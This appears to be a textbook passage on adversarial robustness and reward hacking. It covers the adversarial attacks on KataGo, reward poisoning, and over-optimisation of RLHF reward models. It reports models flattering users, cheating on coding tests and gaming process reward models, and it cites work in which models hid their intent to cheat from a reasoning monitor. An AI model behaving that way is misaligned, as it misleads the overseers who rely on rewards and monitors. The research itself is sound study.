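KataGo was the strongest publicly available Go program in 2022. It learned by playing against itself, using more than 15,000 GPU-days of computing. Its neural network suggests moves and estimates the chance of winning, and a search then looks ahead from the most promising moves. The amount of search is measured in visits per move.

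In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2023), Wang, Gleave and colleagues trained opponents that could query KataGo's network but not read its weights. Each opponent started as a randomly initialized network and played weak early versions of KataGo before stronger ones. When it looked ahead, it used KataGo's network to predict KataGo's replies.

The first opponent trained with 0.13% of the computing power used to train KataGo, and won 99.9% of its games against KataGo playing without search. It secured one corner and left a few weak stones in the much larger area that KataGo controlled. KataGo passed, the opponent passed, and the game ended. The games were scored under a version of the Tromp-Taylor rules, a simple rule set for computer Go. Under these rules the weak stones still counted, and KataGo got no points for the territory around them. Human players would normally have agreed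 that those stones were dead, removed them and given KataGo the win.

Some people suspected that KataGo was following human conventions while the researchers scored it by different ones. Wang and colleagues reply that they had switched off its optional features for human-style play. KataGo's network also receives the rules as an input, and no rule set was more common in its training than the one the researchers used. So KataGo lost under the reward it had trained on, though the same trick would not work in a game where the players agree on which stones are dead.

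The attack was fragile in other ways. When KataGo searched with only 8 visits per move, the opponent's win rate was 15%, or 88% if it modelled KataGo's search accurately. When the researchers prevented KataGo from passing before the result was settled, the opponent lost all 1,000 games. But this patch created a new weakness, because in some positions whoever plays next loses stones and should pass instead. Another opponent learned to set up such positions, and it beat the patched program but not the original.

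### Rings of stones

Wang and colleagues then trained a new opponent against the patched program. It won 97.3% of 1,000 games against the unpatched KataGo at 4,096 visits per move, a setting at which they estimate KataGo is much stronger than the best human players. Its training used about 14% as much computing as KataGo's. The opponent leads KataGo into building a large ring-shaped group of stones, then captures the whole group. KataGo typically estimates its chance of winning at above 99% for most of the game, and often detects the danger only one move before the capture. More search reduces KataGo's losses, but slowly. At 10 million visits per move, which takes over an hour per move on high-end home hardware, KataGo still lost 72% of 50 games.

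The opponent beats a Go program that beats professionals, but it loses to human amateurs. The researchers had therefore not simply trained a stronger player.

People can carry out the attack too. One of the researchers, a Go expert, studied the trained opponent's games and then won more than 90% of games against a top-ranked KataGo bot on a public server, without computer help. The expert also won after giving the bot a nine-stone head start, which would make a human professional practically unbeatable. Players have since used ring attacks against several other leading programs, including Leela Zero and FineArt.

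David Wu, KataGo's developer, explained the likely cause in a comment on *Beyond the Board: Exploring AI Robustness through Go*. Rings are rare in self-play, so the network gets too little data to learn them well, and what it learns from ordinary fights between groups doesn't carry over. In self-play, the network's opponent has the same blind spot and is unlikely to steer the game towards a ring.

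The reward would have penalised each game KataGo lost this way, but too few such games occurred in training. A correct reward can fix mistakes only in states the system reaches during training. KataGo misjudged who was winning, so this looks like a gap in skill rather than goal misgeneralisation.

### Three defences

In December 2022, KataGo's developer began starting 0.08% of its self-play games from ring positions. By May 2023, the ring opponent could not win any of 50 games against a new network using 32 visits per move. Wang and colleagues then trained the opponent further, and it won 47% of 400 games against the same network at 4,096 visits per move.

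In *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024) tested more thorough defences. The first was KataGo's own training on hand-made positions, which had more than doubled by then. For the second, they trained the victim and the opponent in turn for nine rounds. In each round, the victim played 18% of its training games against the latest opponent and the rest against itself, and then the opponent trained against the improved victim.

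For the third defence, Tseng and colleagues trained a Go program with a vision transformer instead of a convolutional network. KataGo and similar programs use convolutional networks, which build up a picture of the board from small neighbourhoods, and this might have explained why they misjudged large rings. A vision transformer can relate distant parts of the board directly. The researchers estimate that their program reached the level of top humans at 32,768 visits.

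New opponents beat all three:

| Defence | New attack | Victim's visits per move | Opponent's win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hand-made positions, December 2023 | gift of two stones | 512 | 91% |
| Hand-made positions, December 2023 | ring | 4,096 | 65% |
| Hand-made positions, May 2024 | ring | 65,536 | 56% |
| Nine rounds of training | ring | 512 | 81% |
| Nine rounds of training | ring | 65,536 | 42% |
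| Vision transformer | ring | 65,536 | 78% |

Most of the new attacks differed from the old one only in details such as the size of the ring or the stones inside it. People find all the variants about equally easy to defend against. In the gift attack, KataGo needlessly gives up two stones and then can't recapture, because the rules forbid repeating an earlier board position. Wu found that the network's predictions for these positions stayed the same when the repetition rule changed. That rule almost never affects the right move, so the network rarely had to learn it.

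Wu's comment also suggests why training against attacks didn't solve the problem. A fight around a ring can take a vast number of forms, and an opponent that finds one that works gains nothing by looking for others. Each round of defence therefore repairs only one or two of many flaws. The opponent also had an advantage because it could train against the finished defence.

The defences did increase the computing needed for attacks. The opponent that won 81% of games after the nine rounds trained with less than 5% of the victim's computing, but it won only 4% when the victim used 4,096 visits. Defending against any one known attack took little computing. Over the nine rounds, the attacks took 18 times as much computing as the defences, so Tseng and colleagues hope that faster ways of finding attacks would let a program train against far more of them. They suspect that self-play itself causes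 the weakness and suggest training methods that maintain a varied population of opponents, though they did not test these.

These results are for networks from 2022 to May 2024, so they don't show how a current Go program would do against an opponent trained specifically to beat it.

### When no attack succeeds

An opponent may fail to win because the victim is strong or because the opponent searched poorly for weaknesses. During the nine rounds, the fifth, sixth and eighth opponents did rather poorly against the victims they had trained on, so those victims could easily have seemed robust. The ninth opponent later beat all of those victims, even when the victims searched deeply. Wang and colleagues also found two weaknesses in KataGo that, as far as they knew, nobody had exploited before, although enthusiasts and professionals had used it for years.

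A failed search is more useful for comparing policies. *Beyond Reasoning* (2025) describes opponents trained against frozen versions of Solly, a program that plays the bluffing game Liar's Poker. They earned about 1 point per round against an early version and progressively less against later ones. *Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports a similar test, in which a policy trained alone was easier to exploit than almost all the policies trained in two-player settings, some of which had faced a population of opponents. Because each test used the same method of attack throughout, the results are decent evidence of which policy is harder to exploit by that method.

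### Poisoned rewards

A proof can sometimes show that an attack is impossible, which a failed search for one can't. In reward poisoning, an attacker changes the reward signal during training so that the learner adopts a policy of the attacker's choosing. In *When Can You Poison Rewards?*, Aguilar Escamilla, Hong and colleagues (2026) worked out when this is possible if the total amount by which the attacker can change the rewards is limited.

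They test whether there is a false reward function that leaves the reward for the attacker's preferred actions unchanged but makes each of them better than every alternative. If so, the attacker has to falsify rewards only when the learner does something else. A good learning algorithm will choose other actions less and less often, so the average amount of falsification per round of training shrinks towards zero. If no such function exists, an attacker facing a standard algorithm has to keep falsifying rewards for as long as training lasts.

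Whether an attacker can make a learning algorithm choose a particular action depends on how the rewards for different actions are related. Suppose a delivery robot can travel at 1, 2 or 3 metres per second, and its learning algorithm assumes that reward is a straight-line function of speed. An attacker may easily be able to make the robot choose 3, but cannot make it choose 2, because the middle of a straight line is never higher than both ends.

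The theorem requires rewards and transition probabilities to be linear in some set of features. Most realistic tasks don't meet this condition, so the researchers had an algorithm learn approximate linear descriptions of three simulated control tasks. The attacker's aims included making a running robot go backwards and making a car climb the wrong hill. When the test predicted that an attack would work, the attack succeeded in at least 97% of cases on each task. When the test predicted failure, the attack failed in 88% to 93% of cases. That is good for an approximation, but roughly one in ten attacks predicted to fail still succeeded.

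*Enhancing Security in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes how attackers can also poison stored data before training begins, including the human comparisons that developers use to train reward models for language models.

### Attacks that leave the task possible

A bad result is harder to interpret when an opponent can interfere with an agent's actions than it is in Go. *When Actions Disappear* (2026) describes an attacker that learned to remove options from agents trained by self-play in small poker games. The learned removals did more harm than the same number of random ones, and the victims didn't recover when they continued training under attack. In one version of Leduc poker, a simplified game used in research, a victim's average result fell from −0.06 to about −1.9. Removing options can also lower the best result any player could get, so some of that loss may have been unavoidable.

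This matters for training as well as testing, because many researchers train agents under attack to make them robust. *Reward-Preserving Attacks For Robust Reinforcement Learning* (Schott, Gherbi and colleagues, 2026) uses a narrow bridge to illustrate the difficulty. An agent with badly distorted observations can wander off course on open ground and come back, but on the bridge the same distortion makes it fall, however well it has learned. An attack with the same strength everywhere is therefore either too mild to teach the agent much on open ground or so strong that the agent can't cross the bridge. In the second case the agent gets no reward to learn from, as in the mazes where a wall blocks off the cheese.

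Schott and colleagues therefore vary the strength from state to state. They allow an attack only if

$$Q_{\text{attacked}}(s,a) \ \ge\ Q_{\text{worst}}(s,a) + \alpha\,\big[Q_{\text{normal}}(s,a) - Q_{\text{worst}}(s,a)\big].$$

Each Q is the best return that an agent adapting to the conditions could still get after taking action a in state s. The three conditions are this attack, the worst permitted attack, and no attack. The number α, between 0 and 1, sets how much of the difference between the no-attack and worst-attack returns must remain achievable. If crossing the bridge is worth 10 points normally and 0 under the worst attack, then at α = 0.6 the attack must leave at least 6 points achievable.

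The scaling also makes the agent less cautious than a worst-case planner. In the earlier choice between a bridge and a road, the bridge worked 95% of the time in a west wind and 75% in an east wind, while the road worked 80% of the time in either. If the west wind is normal and the attack does all the damage it is allowed to, the bridge succeeds with probability 0.75 + 0.2α, which is better than the road whenever α is above 0.25. A worst-case planner therefore takes the road, while an agent trained at α = 0.6 takes the bridge. Whether that is wise depends on how often the wind blows from the east, which α does not measure.

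The researchers started with an agent that could already control HalfCheetah, a simulated two-legged runner, and trained it further while distorting its observations. Agents trained at one fixed attack strength coped well with that strength but not with much weaker or stronger attacks. Training at random strengths protected agents against a wider range of attacks. Training with scaled attacks at α = 0.6 worked better than training at random strengths at every level tested, including with no attack.

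This evidence is promising but narrow, since it comes from one simulated body and three training runs per setting. The researchers left attacks on the dynamics, such as the wind on the bridge, for future work. The guarantee is also only approximate in practice, because the best possible return under each attack is unknown and the method estimates it from a slightly older copy of the agent. If that copy responds poorly to some attacks, the estimate may be wrong.

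### Seventeen robust algorithms compared

Developers of robust algorithms usually test them against the kind of disturbance they had in mind. In October 2026, Chen, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *RobustRLlib*, published a benchmark that puts 17 such algorithms through a common set of tests, with six standard algorithms for comparison. It covers six kinds of shift:

- **dynamics**, such as friction, gravity or a push;
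- **observations**, such as sensor noise;
- **actions**, when the robot carries out a command inaccurately;
- **rewards or costs**, when the feedback is noisy or biased;
- **delay** in sensing or acting;
- **meaning**, such as a goal that has moved or a scene that looks different.

The researchers train each algorithm five times on the normal version of a task, using its usual procedure. They then freeze the policies and run them all on the same disturbances, with 20 episodes per condition. The full benchmark has 273 settings, some chosen at random, some fixed, and some computed to counter the policy.

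The main comparison covered 14 of the robust algorithms and all six standard ones. The robust group scored higher on average at every level of disturbance, but its lead shrank from 10.3 points at the mildest level to 5.1 at the most severe, on a scale where 0 and 100 are fixed reference scores for each task. Both groups did much worse as the disturbances grew.

Robustness to one kind of shift sometimes carried over to another. Among the algorithms that learn by interacting with the environment, one that trains under randomly varied physics did best against changes in dynamics, which it was designed for, and against delays in acting. Another, which trains against an adversary that distorts its observations, did best against disturbed observations and disturbed actions. Among algorithms that learn from a fixed set of data, the best performer depended on the kind of shift. Chen and colleagues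 conclude that the shift an algorithm was built for doesn't reliably predict where it will do best. Part of an algorithm's score comes from the standard method it builds on, so a good result on an unexpected shift may have little to do with its robust training.

Combined shifts lowered scores more than any single shift. The researchers took the strongest algorithm of each type and applied several shifts together to a hopping robot and to an arm that pushes objects. Both algorithms fell below half their normal scores. Delay alone cut the hopping robot's score by about two-thirds, because the robot falls if a correction comes late, while moving the arm's goal cut its score by about a quarter.

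The size of a disturbance was also a poor guide to its effect. For a robot policy that works from camera images and written instructions, blurring that changed the image by 13% cut performance to a third of normal, while a change in brightness about seven times as large made almost no difference.

Most of these scores measure how well a policy keeps earning the task's own reward, so they can't reveal a fault in that reward. In one exception, researchers trained several algorithms to open a drawer with a robot arm and also recorded whether each episode stayed within a set limit on strain to the arm's joints. An algorithm that trains under varied physics matched the best task performance, 99.6%, but exceeded the limit in every episode. SPiDR, which includes such limits in its training, performed equally well and stayed within the limit 84% of the time.

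## Experiments on learned rewards for language models

Nobody has a formula for a helpful answer, so developers of language models usually learn the reward from people's choices. They show people pairs of answers, ask which is better, and train a neural network, called a reward model, to predict the choice. They then train the language model to raise the reward model's score. KataGo's reward was correct, and exposing the program's weaknesses took a trained opponent. A reward model, however, only estimates what people prefer, and ordinary training to raise its score can be enough to expose its errors.

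### How a reward model becomes the objective

The usual procedure, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), begins with a language model that has learned to imitate good answers. This starting model writes the pairs of answers that people compare. The reward model R gives each answer y to a prompt x a score. A standard assumption, the Bradley–Terry model, converts scores into the chance that a person prefers one answer to another:

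$$P(y_1 \text{ preferred to } y_0) = \frac{1}{1+e^{R(x,y_0)-R(x,y_1)}}.$$

A lead of one point means a 73% chance, and a lead of three points means 95%. Training adjusts R until these chances fit the recorded choices as well as possible. Reinforcement learning then looks for a policy π, here the language model itself, that maximises

$$\mathbb{E}\big[R(x,y)\big] - \beta\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{start}}).$$

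The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence measures how far the new model has moved from the starting one. It is the average, over answers the new model writes, of the natural logarithm of the ratio of each answer's probability under the new model to its probability under the starting model. The divergence is measured in nats, and β sets the penalty per nat.

As with other proxies, training produces an environment shift and adversarial pressure at once. The model's answers become less like the ones that people compared, and training reinforces any answers that the reward model overrates. As a result, the score keeps rising while the answers stop improving or get worse, which researchers call over-optimisation.

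In *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Ackermann, Ishida and Sugiyama (2025) study a small reward model in a simple task where each action is a point in a square and the true reward is a bumpy surface over that square. The reward model was accurate around the starting policy's actions. As the policy moved away from them, the model became less accurate, and the true reward rose for a while and then declined.

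They also prove that more comparisons of the same kind may not help. With unlimited data from the starting model, the reward model converges on the best approximation of human preferences for that model's answers. Unless the reward model can reproduce human preferences exactly, a different approximation is usually best for later answers, much as the straight line that best fits one part of a curve fits the next part badly.

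Fluri and colleagues (2025) proved a related result in *The Perils of Optimizing Learned Reward Functions*. For a given distribution of data, a low enough average error in the reward model guarantees that the optimised policy will lose little true reward. But for any fixed level of error, however low, some realistic distributions allow a large loss. Suppose a reward model overrates one kind of answer by 20 points, and that kind makes up one in 10,000 of the answers in the data. The average error is only 0.002 points, yet training can produce a policy that writes only that kind of answer. They also found that similar problems persist when training penalises the policy for moving away from the starting model.

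### Nonsense that outscores good answers

A direct way to look for such errors is to optimise text against a reward model and read the output. In *Fooling Reward Models with Gibberish*, Zhang, Huo and colleagues (2026) applied this method to Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B, which ranked first on the RewardBench 2 benchmark. They used reinforcement learning to train a language model to produce high-scoring text, with a set-up that took the search outside readable language. The search used only the reward model's scores and had no KL penalty.

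GPT-5's reference answers to 100 test prompts scored 17.48 on average, while nonsense produced by two versions of the search averaged 33.64 and 43.78. In the first version, 97.6% of the outputs scored higher than GPT-5's answer to the same prompt, and in the second, all 800 did. For a prompt requesting a five-sentence story about a girl and her dog, a mix of programming terms and scraps of several languages scored higher than GPT-5's story. Results on a second reward model were similar, with success rates of 97.9% and 92.9%.

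Random nonsense scored −3.42 on average and never outscored a reference answer. Unfamiliar text alone was therefore not enough to make the reward model fail, and it failed only when an optimiser searched for failures.

Ordinary training would penalize such text, with the size of the penalty depending on β. Suppose an output has 2,048 tokens (the word fragments that models read and write) and each is e¹⁰ times more likely under the new model than under the starting one. The divergence is then about 20,000 nats. At β = 0.05 the penalty is about 1,000 points, far more than the nonsense could gain, but at β = 0.0001 it is only about 2.

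### Models that grade reasoning steps

For mathematics, developers also use process reward models, which score each step of a solution instead of the whole answer. *Reward Under Attack* (Tiwari, Tomar and colleagues, 2026) tested two families of these models. The Skywork models estimate the chance that a solution will succeed, and the score after the last step is used as the score for the whole solution. The Qwen model looks for the first mistake, and the lowest step score is used instead. Scores run from 0 to 1.

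The researchers first edited existing solutions. Rephrasing a solution without changing its logic should barely change its score, and it lowered the average by only 0.01 for Qwen and 0.02 for the larger Skywork model. Inserting a false assumption lowered the average by 0.78 for Qwen but only 0.15 for Skywork. Removing the question lowered it by only 0.07 for Qwen and 0.20 for Skywork.

They then searched for 100-token sequences that would raise the scores of flawed solutions. On problems the search had not used, the sequence for the smaller Skywork model raised the average score from 0.31 to 0.92. The larger Skywork model's average rose by only 0.06, and Qwen's fell slightly.

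Finally, they trained a small language model on problems from a hard American mathematics competition, with a process reward model as the only source of reward. Qwen had resisted the token search, but that resistance evidently did not carry over to training. The reward it gave reached 1.0 within 100 steps, while accuracy dropped to zero. The policy had learned to write one sentence saying that it would solve the problem step by step, and then stop. That sentence contains no mistake, so its lowest step score is perfect.

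With the smaller Skywork model, reward rose from about 0.1 to above 0.8 while accuracy peaked at 3–4%. To find out what the policy had learned, the researchers rephrased its solutions to new problems. Before rephrasing, the original model's solutions averaged 0.246 and the trained model's averaged 0.641. Rephrasing lowered the trained model's average to 0.472, so about 43% of the gain came from wording. The earlier test had found almost no sensitivity to wording, but it used the larger Skywork model and unoptimised solutions.

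The policy in these runs had only 1.5 billion parameters and could solve almost none of the problems at the start. A stronger model would have produced more correct solutions to reward, so the size of the failure may not generalize.

### Good and hacked answers in pairs

Optimising against a reward model shows that it has errors but not which everyday mistakes it makes. To identify these mistakes, *HARVE* (Liu, Bo and colleagues, 2026) introduces a benchmark of 1,203 matched pairs, each containing a good answer and a "hacked" one that looks as good but has a planted fault. The 13 kinds of fault include citing authority that doesn't support the claim, agreeing too readily with the user, and leaving out necessary caveats. For the 784 pairs on law, policy and compliance, two New York attorneys prepared the good answers, a language model planted the faults, and law students checked the results.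 The good and hacked answers in these pairs are almost the same length on average, so a bias towards long answers can't explain much of a reward model's preference between them. The other 419 pairs came from an existing benchmark.

Eight open reward models scored the good answer higher on between 67.5% and 84.1% of the 967 test pairs, where guessing would give 50%. Some results within those averages were much worse. For example, when the fault was a missing caveat, one model with 3 billion parameters picked the good answer only 21% of the time. Larger models weren't reliably more accurate, since the largest, with 20 billion parameters, had a lower average than another 3-billion model.

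Liu, Bo and colleagues also propose a repair that needs no retraining. The last step of such a reward model is a weighted sum, $R = w^\top h$, where h is a list of numbers that the network computes from the prompt and answer. They take pairs where the reward model was fooled and average the change in h from the good answer to the hacked one. Doing this for several kinds of fault gives several directions, and P denotes projection onto the space they span. The new weights are

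$$w_{\text{new}} = w - \alpha P w.$$

At α = 1, changes in h along those directions no longer affect the score. The edit raised accuracy on the targeted faults by an average of 21.1 percentage points, 13.7 points more than the better of two retraining methods. On the other faults, five of the reward models improved slightly and three got slightly worse.

The values of α that worked best ranged from 1.1 to 2.5, so the edited models penalise the misleading features rather than just ignoring them. An optimiser could exploit this penalty, for example by adding unnecessary caveats. Nobody has checked whether this happens, because the researchers tested the edited models only on fixed pairs and never trained a policy on them.

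### Renewing the reward model

Developers who keep the reward model fixed have to constrain the policy with a KL penalty or something like the correlated-proxy method of Liu, Sun and Zheng. Developers can instead collect new comparisons on the policy's current answers, retrain the reward model and optimise again.

Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025), in *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, simulated four rounds of RLHF, retraining the reward model each round. A reward model with 7 billion parameters stood in for human judges, supplying preferences on 1,000 instructions per round, and its score was treated as the true one. The learned reward models had 70 million parameters and the policy had 410 million. After a single round, the true score fell below zero once the policy had moved about 200 nats from its start. With retraining, the gap between the learned and true scores narrowed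 each round. By the fourth round, the true score stayed positive even at large distances when training restarted from the original model. Most of the improvement came by the third round, and some over-optimisation remained after the fourth whatever choices the researchers made.

They compared choices at three points in the process, starting with which comparisons to train the reward model on. Using the comparisons from all rounds worked best. Using only the newest comparisons, or an equally large sample from all rounds, worked less well but still much better than a single round. Fresh comparisons seem to help by themselves, since the reward model trained on only the newest ones had no more data than the first reward model. Keeping the old comparisons helps further, at least partly because it adds data.

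The researchers next compared four ways to use the reward models from earlier rounds. The policy could optimise the newest model, the models' average score, their lowest score, or a single model made by averaging their weights. With the small reward models, the choice made little difference. With reward models of 160 million parameters, optimising the average or lowest score gave results close to those from pooling all the data.

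The results depended heavily on which policy each round started from. Returning to the original model each round was the most reliable, though it discards what the policy has learned. Continuing from the latest policy was the worst. Those runs over-optimised again in the second round, and their average true score did not rise above zero in the third or fourth. By then the policy's answers had become so uniform that training had few alternatives to reinforce. Starting each round partway between the previous round's starting and final models produced steady improvement, but did not rescue the runs that had over-optimised most severely. A better reward model therefore doesn't necessarily repair a policy that has already exploited a worse one.

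### Reweighting old comparisons

New comparisons cost time and money. Ackermann and colleagues get some of the benefit of retraining without any, by giving more weight to the old comparisons that resemble what the current policy writes. If the starting model wrote a preferred answer $y_w$ and a rejected one $y_l$, the weight of that pair is

$$\frac{\pi_{\text{now}}(y_w|x)\;\pi_{\text{now}}(y_l|x)}{\pi_{\text{start}}(y_w|x)\;\pi_{\text{start}}(y_l|x)}.$$

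If the current policy is three times as likely to write the preferred answer and half as likely to write the rejected one, the pair counts 1.5 times. A person's choice between two texts doesn't depend on which model wrote them, so the probability of that choice cancels out of the ratio and the researchers need no new labels. This assumes that people's preferences have stayed the same. With these weights and enough data, the reward model converges on the best approximation for the current policy's answers. The researchers train a policy, reweight the pairs, retrain the reward model and repeat, usually for two or three stages. They also move the reference point of the KL penalty to the latest policy, because the reward model should now be most accurate there.

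On a summarisation task with a 1-billion-parameter model, ordinary RLHF beat the reference summaries 62.9% of the time, while the three-stage method beat them 73.6% of the time. On a chatbot task, the gains were only about 3 percentage points.

The reweighting may account for only a minor share of the improvement. In a separate comparison on the summarisation task, ordinary training won 59.6% of the time, training with only the moved reference point won 67.5%, and the full method won 71.7%. Moving the reference point produced about two-thirds of the gain in this comparison, but the split is rough because each figure comes from a single run.

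The weights used for language models were also nearly equal. Raw weights vary so much that a few pairs would dominate, so the researchers raised each weight to the power 0.001. A pair that has become e¹⁰⁰ times less likely under the current policy still counts about 90% as much as one whose probability hasn't changed. In the small task with points in a square, they used the full weights, and the method came close to the best possible policy.

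Weights cannot supply information that the old comparisons lack. If the policy has learned a trick that appears in none of the old answers, the comparisons contain no judgment of it, just as Lavaland's training maps contained no evidence about lava.

### Training against known attacks

Developers can also attack a reward model and train it on the results. In *Unifying Adversarial Robustness and Training Across Text Scoring Models*, Tamber, Oyarhoseini and Lin (2026) made small changes to rejected answers until they outscored the preferred ones. In training, they penalised the reward model whenever a tampered text scored higher than the original, and combined this penalty with several related methods.

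The combined training lowered the success rate of simple typing-level edits from 93% to 63%, and that of word-fragment swaps chosen with access to the model's internals from 95% to 65%. Attacks that swapped in words that fit the context still succeeded 97% of the time, down from 99%, but needed an average of 83 steps instead of 49. Inserting an unrelated sentence into a good answer raised its score in 0.03% of cases, down from 2.3%. Average accuracy on two benchmarks fell slightly, from 63.3% to 62.9%.

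They then trained language models with 8 billion parameters using the ordinary and the hardened reward models. Another language model, Gemini 3 Flash, compared their answers to about 1,800 prompts. It preferred the answers from the hardened version 46.3% of the time and those from the ordinary version 42.6%, and the rest were ties. With a stronger KL penalty, the figures were 46.1% and 39.9%. The advantage is statistically significant but modest.

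A more heavily hardened reward model predicted unseen comparisons less accurately than the ordinary one, but policies trained on it also won against those trained on the ordinary model. This fits the result of Fluri and colleagues, since being accurate on a fixed set of comparisons is different from being safe to optimise.

### A hacker and an auditor

Beigi, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Reward Auditing for Active Detection and Mitigation of Reward Hacking*, leave the reward model unchanged and train a second network, the auditor, to recognise answers that exploit it. The auditor learns from a "hacker", a language model that is rewarded with the reward model's score plus a bonus for answers that the auditor classifies as genuine. The auditor's input is the list of numbers that the reward model computes just before its final score, rather than the text. These numbers separate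 genuine answers from exploits when the score does not. On 500 of each, all with high scores, the average reward was 0.91 for genuine answers and 0.89 for exploits. The auditor's average confidence that an answer was genuine was 0.89 for genuine answers and 0.21 for exploits.

The researchers then freeze the auditor and train an ordinary policy on the reward

$$R(x,y)\cdot A(x,y)^{\gamma},$$

where A is the auditor's confidence and γ sets the severity. At γ = 2, a confidence of 0.89 leaves 79% of the reward and a confidence of 0.21 leaves 4%. (The rule needs positive scores, because shrinking a negative one would raise it.)

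They tested this on flattery, excessive length and cheating on visible coding tests. The table gives results for a model with 8 billion parameters. The third column of figures gives the results when they retrained the reward model with the hacker's answers and used no auditor.

| Measure | Starting model | Ordinary RLHF | Retrained reward model | Auditor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gives in to a user who is wrong (%) | 34.1 | 67.6 | 43.1 | 36.4 |
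| Helpfulness score | 44.8 | 79.2 | 70.4 | 78.6 |
| Length of summary (tokens) | 142 | 341 | 184 | 157 |
| Cheats on coding tests (%) | 3.8 | 56.9 | 32.3 | 18.4 |
| Passes hidden coding tests (%) | 31.6 | 37.1 | 36.8 | 38.4 |

The auditor removed most of the flattery and length that RLHF had added, with little or no loss of quality. Cheating on code fell by two-thirds but remained nearly five times as common as in the starting model.

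The auditor requires an extra round of adversarial training and access to the reward model's internals. It misclassified between 4% and 9% of answers of each kind, and genuine answers lost about a fifth of their reward. It also worked less well on unfamiliar exploits. An auditor trained only on flattery reduced cheating on code from 61% to 48%, while one trained on code reduced it to 20%. Exploits carried over to new tasks more readily than the auditor's defence did. A model trained only to cheat on code gave in to mistaken users 59% of the time, up from 36%.

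Beigi and colleagues argue that a frozen auditor will hold up because it has already faced a hacker trained to evade it. The Go experiments give some reason to doubt this, since a new opponent beat the program that had trained through nine rounds of attacks. Here, the final policy gets full reward for any answer that both networks wrongly accept, so training it searches for such answers, just as training the hacker did.

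### When the policy and the evaluator adapt to each other

In their survey of reward hacking in large models, Wang and colleagues raise a general objection to repairing evaluators. Each repair changes what the policy is optimising, so the policy adapts, and the policy and evaluator may settle on shared blind spots. The reward hacking would then continue in a form that the evaluator can't detect, and every measurement that depends on the evaluator would look fine.

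Baker and colleagues tested ways to catch cheating by models that write code. A monitor that read the models' written reasoning caught more cheating than one that saw only their actions. But when the experimenters made the monitor's verdict part of the reward, models learned to stop mentioning the intention to cheat in their reasoning and kept cheating.

The survey also cites Wolf and colleagues in support, though their simulation results mostly suggest the opposite, since the learned and true scores moved closer together in each round. One difference is that each round of their simulation brought new verdicts from an unchanging judge that was right by definition, whereas in the coding experiment the monitor became part of the target and no independent judge corrected it. Retraining should therefore help as long as the new labels come from a source that the policy cannot fool. Human judges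 don't fully meet that condition, because a policy can learn to write answers that persuade people without being right, and a new round of comparisons would then reward those answers.

### A stronger model in place of people

Few of these studies could have detected that problem, because a model did most of the judging. Wolf and colleagues defined the true reward as the score of a larger reward model. Ackermann and colleagues did the same in most experiments, and used GPT-4.1 nano in one. Beigi and colleagues used GPT-4 to decide which programs counted as cheating. Using a model as the judge makes thousands of comparisons practical and gives the experimenter an exact true score. A small network imitating a larger one may also resemble a large network imitating people. But human judges get tired and differ in their preferences, and a single larger model doesn't reproduce those effects. If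 the larger model shares a weakness with the small one, a policy that exploits the weakness will appear to improve.

This could have affected the reweighting results. The reweighting study used Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B-v0.2 as its judge, and Zhang and colleagues got high rewards for nonsense from a reward model in a later generation of the same series. The policies in the reweighting study stayed much closer to normal language, so they probably didn't exploit such extreme errors, but milder shared errors would be hard to notice.

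This difficulty disappears when an answer can be checked, as with the hidden coding tests in the auditor study and the competition problems that Tiwari and colleagues used. The known answers to the competition problems showed that the policy with a perfect reward had solved none of them.

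## Audits of published driving rewards and trials on physical robots

Some pairs of trips are easy to rank, even though driving has no answer key. Almost everyone would rather a car stayed parked than set off and crashed. An auditor can check a published reward against this preference without training a policy, by adding up the points for each outcome and seeing whether staying parked scores higher.

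In *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving*, Knox and colleagues audited rewards from 19 papers published between 2017 and 2020. Thirteen were all the papers on reinforcement learning for driving they could find at leading robotics and machine learning venues, and the other six came from respected venues that focus on driving. They arbitrarily picked ten to study closely and wrote to those papers' authors for missing details. All the papers describe academic research, and the objectives of deployed robotaxis may differ considerably.

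### Eight checks

The audit applied eight checks. Failing any of the first four means the reward has a fault, while failing any of the last four is only a warning.

| Check | What counts as a failure | What the audit found |
|---|---|---|
| Unsafe shaping | hints about how to drive, with no guarantee that the best policy stays the same | hints in 13 of 19 publications, and arguably in 2 more |
| Order of preference | a trip that people agree is worse scores higher | 7 of 9 rewards scored a crash above staying parked |
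| Risk tolerance | driving pays at a crash rate that people would not accept | all 9 failed |
| Loopholes | a trained policy's bad habit earns extra reward | no catastrophic cases, one mild one |
| Missing outcomes | the formula omits something people care about | no count |
| Double counting | two terms measure the same outcome | no count |
| Trial and error | designers tuned the reward until the agent looked good | all 8 whose authors described the process |
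| Incomplete description | the paper omits part of the reward, the discount factor, the time step or the conditions that end a trip | 9 of 10 |

The second and third checks cover nine rewards because collisions appear to be impossible in the tenth paper's task.

Typical hints were penalties for changing lanes or leaving the centre of the lane, and points for overtaking. These are reasonable in ordinary traffic, but a penalty for changing lanes also discourages a car from moving away from a pedestrian behaving unpredictably. Eight of the ten closely studied papers used hints, and none of them separated the hints from the true reward or offered the kind of guarantee that potential-based shaping provides. A mild loophole appeared in a racing game, where the car kept to the middle of the track instead of taking the fastest line because the reward function rewarded staying in the middle.

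### The crash rate at which driving beats parking

Isele and colleagues published a reward in 2018 for a car turning at an intersection, and it is short enough to work through by hand. The car gets 1 point for reaching the other side, loses 10 for a collision and loses 0.01 for every time step of 0.2 seconds. Knox and colleagues assume that a successful turn takes 4 seconds, that a crash happens halfway, and that a car which never moves runs into the 20-second time limit. Without discounting, the three outcomes are worth:

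- success: 1 − 20 × 0.01 = 0.8
- crash: −10 − 10 × 0.01 = −10.1
- staying put: −100 × 0.01 = −1

If the car succeeds with probability p, driving and staying put are worth the same when

$$0.8\,p - 10.1\,(1-p) = -1, \qquad\text{so}\qquad p = \frac{9.1}{10.9} \approx 0.835.$$

A car that crashes on fewer than about one turn in six therefore earns more by driving than by waiting. The turn is about 20 metres long, so the break-even point is one crash every 0.11 km.

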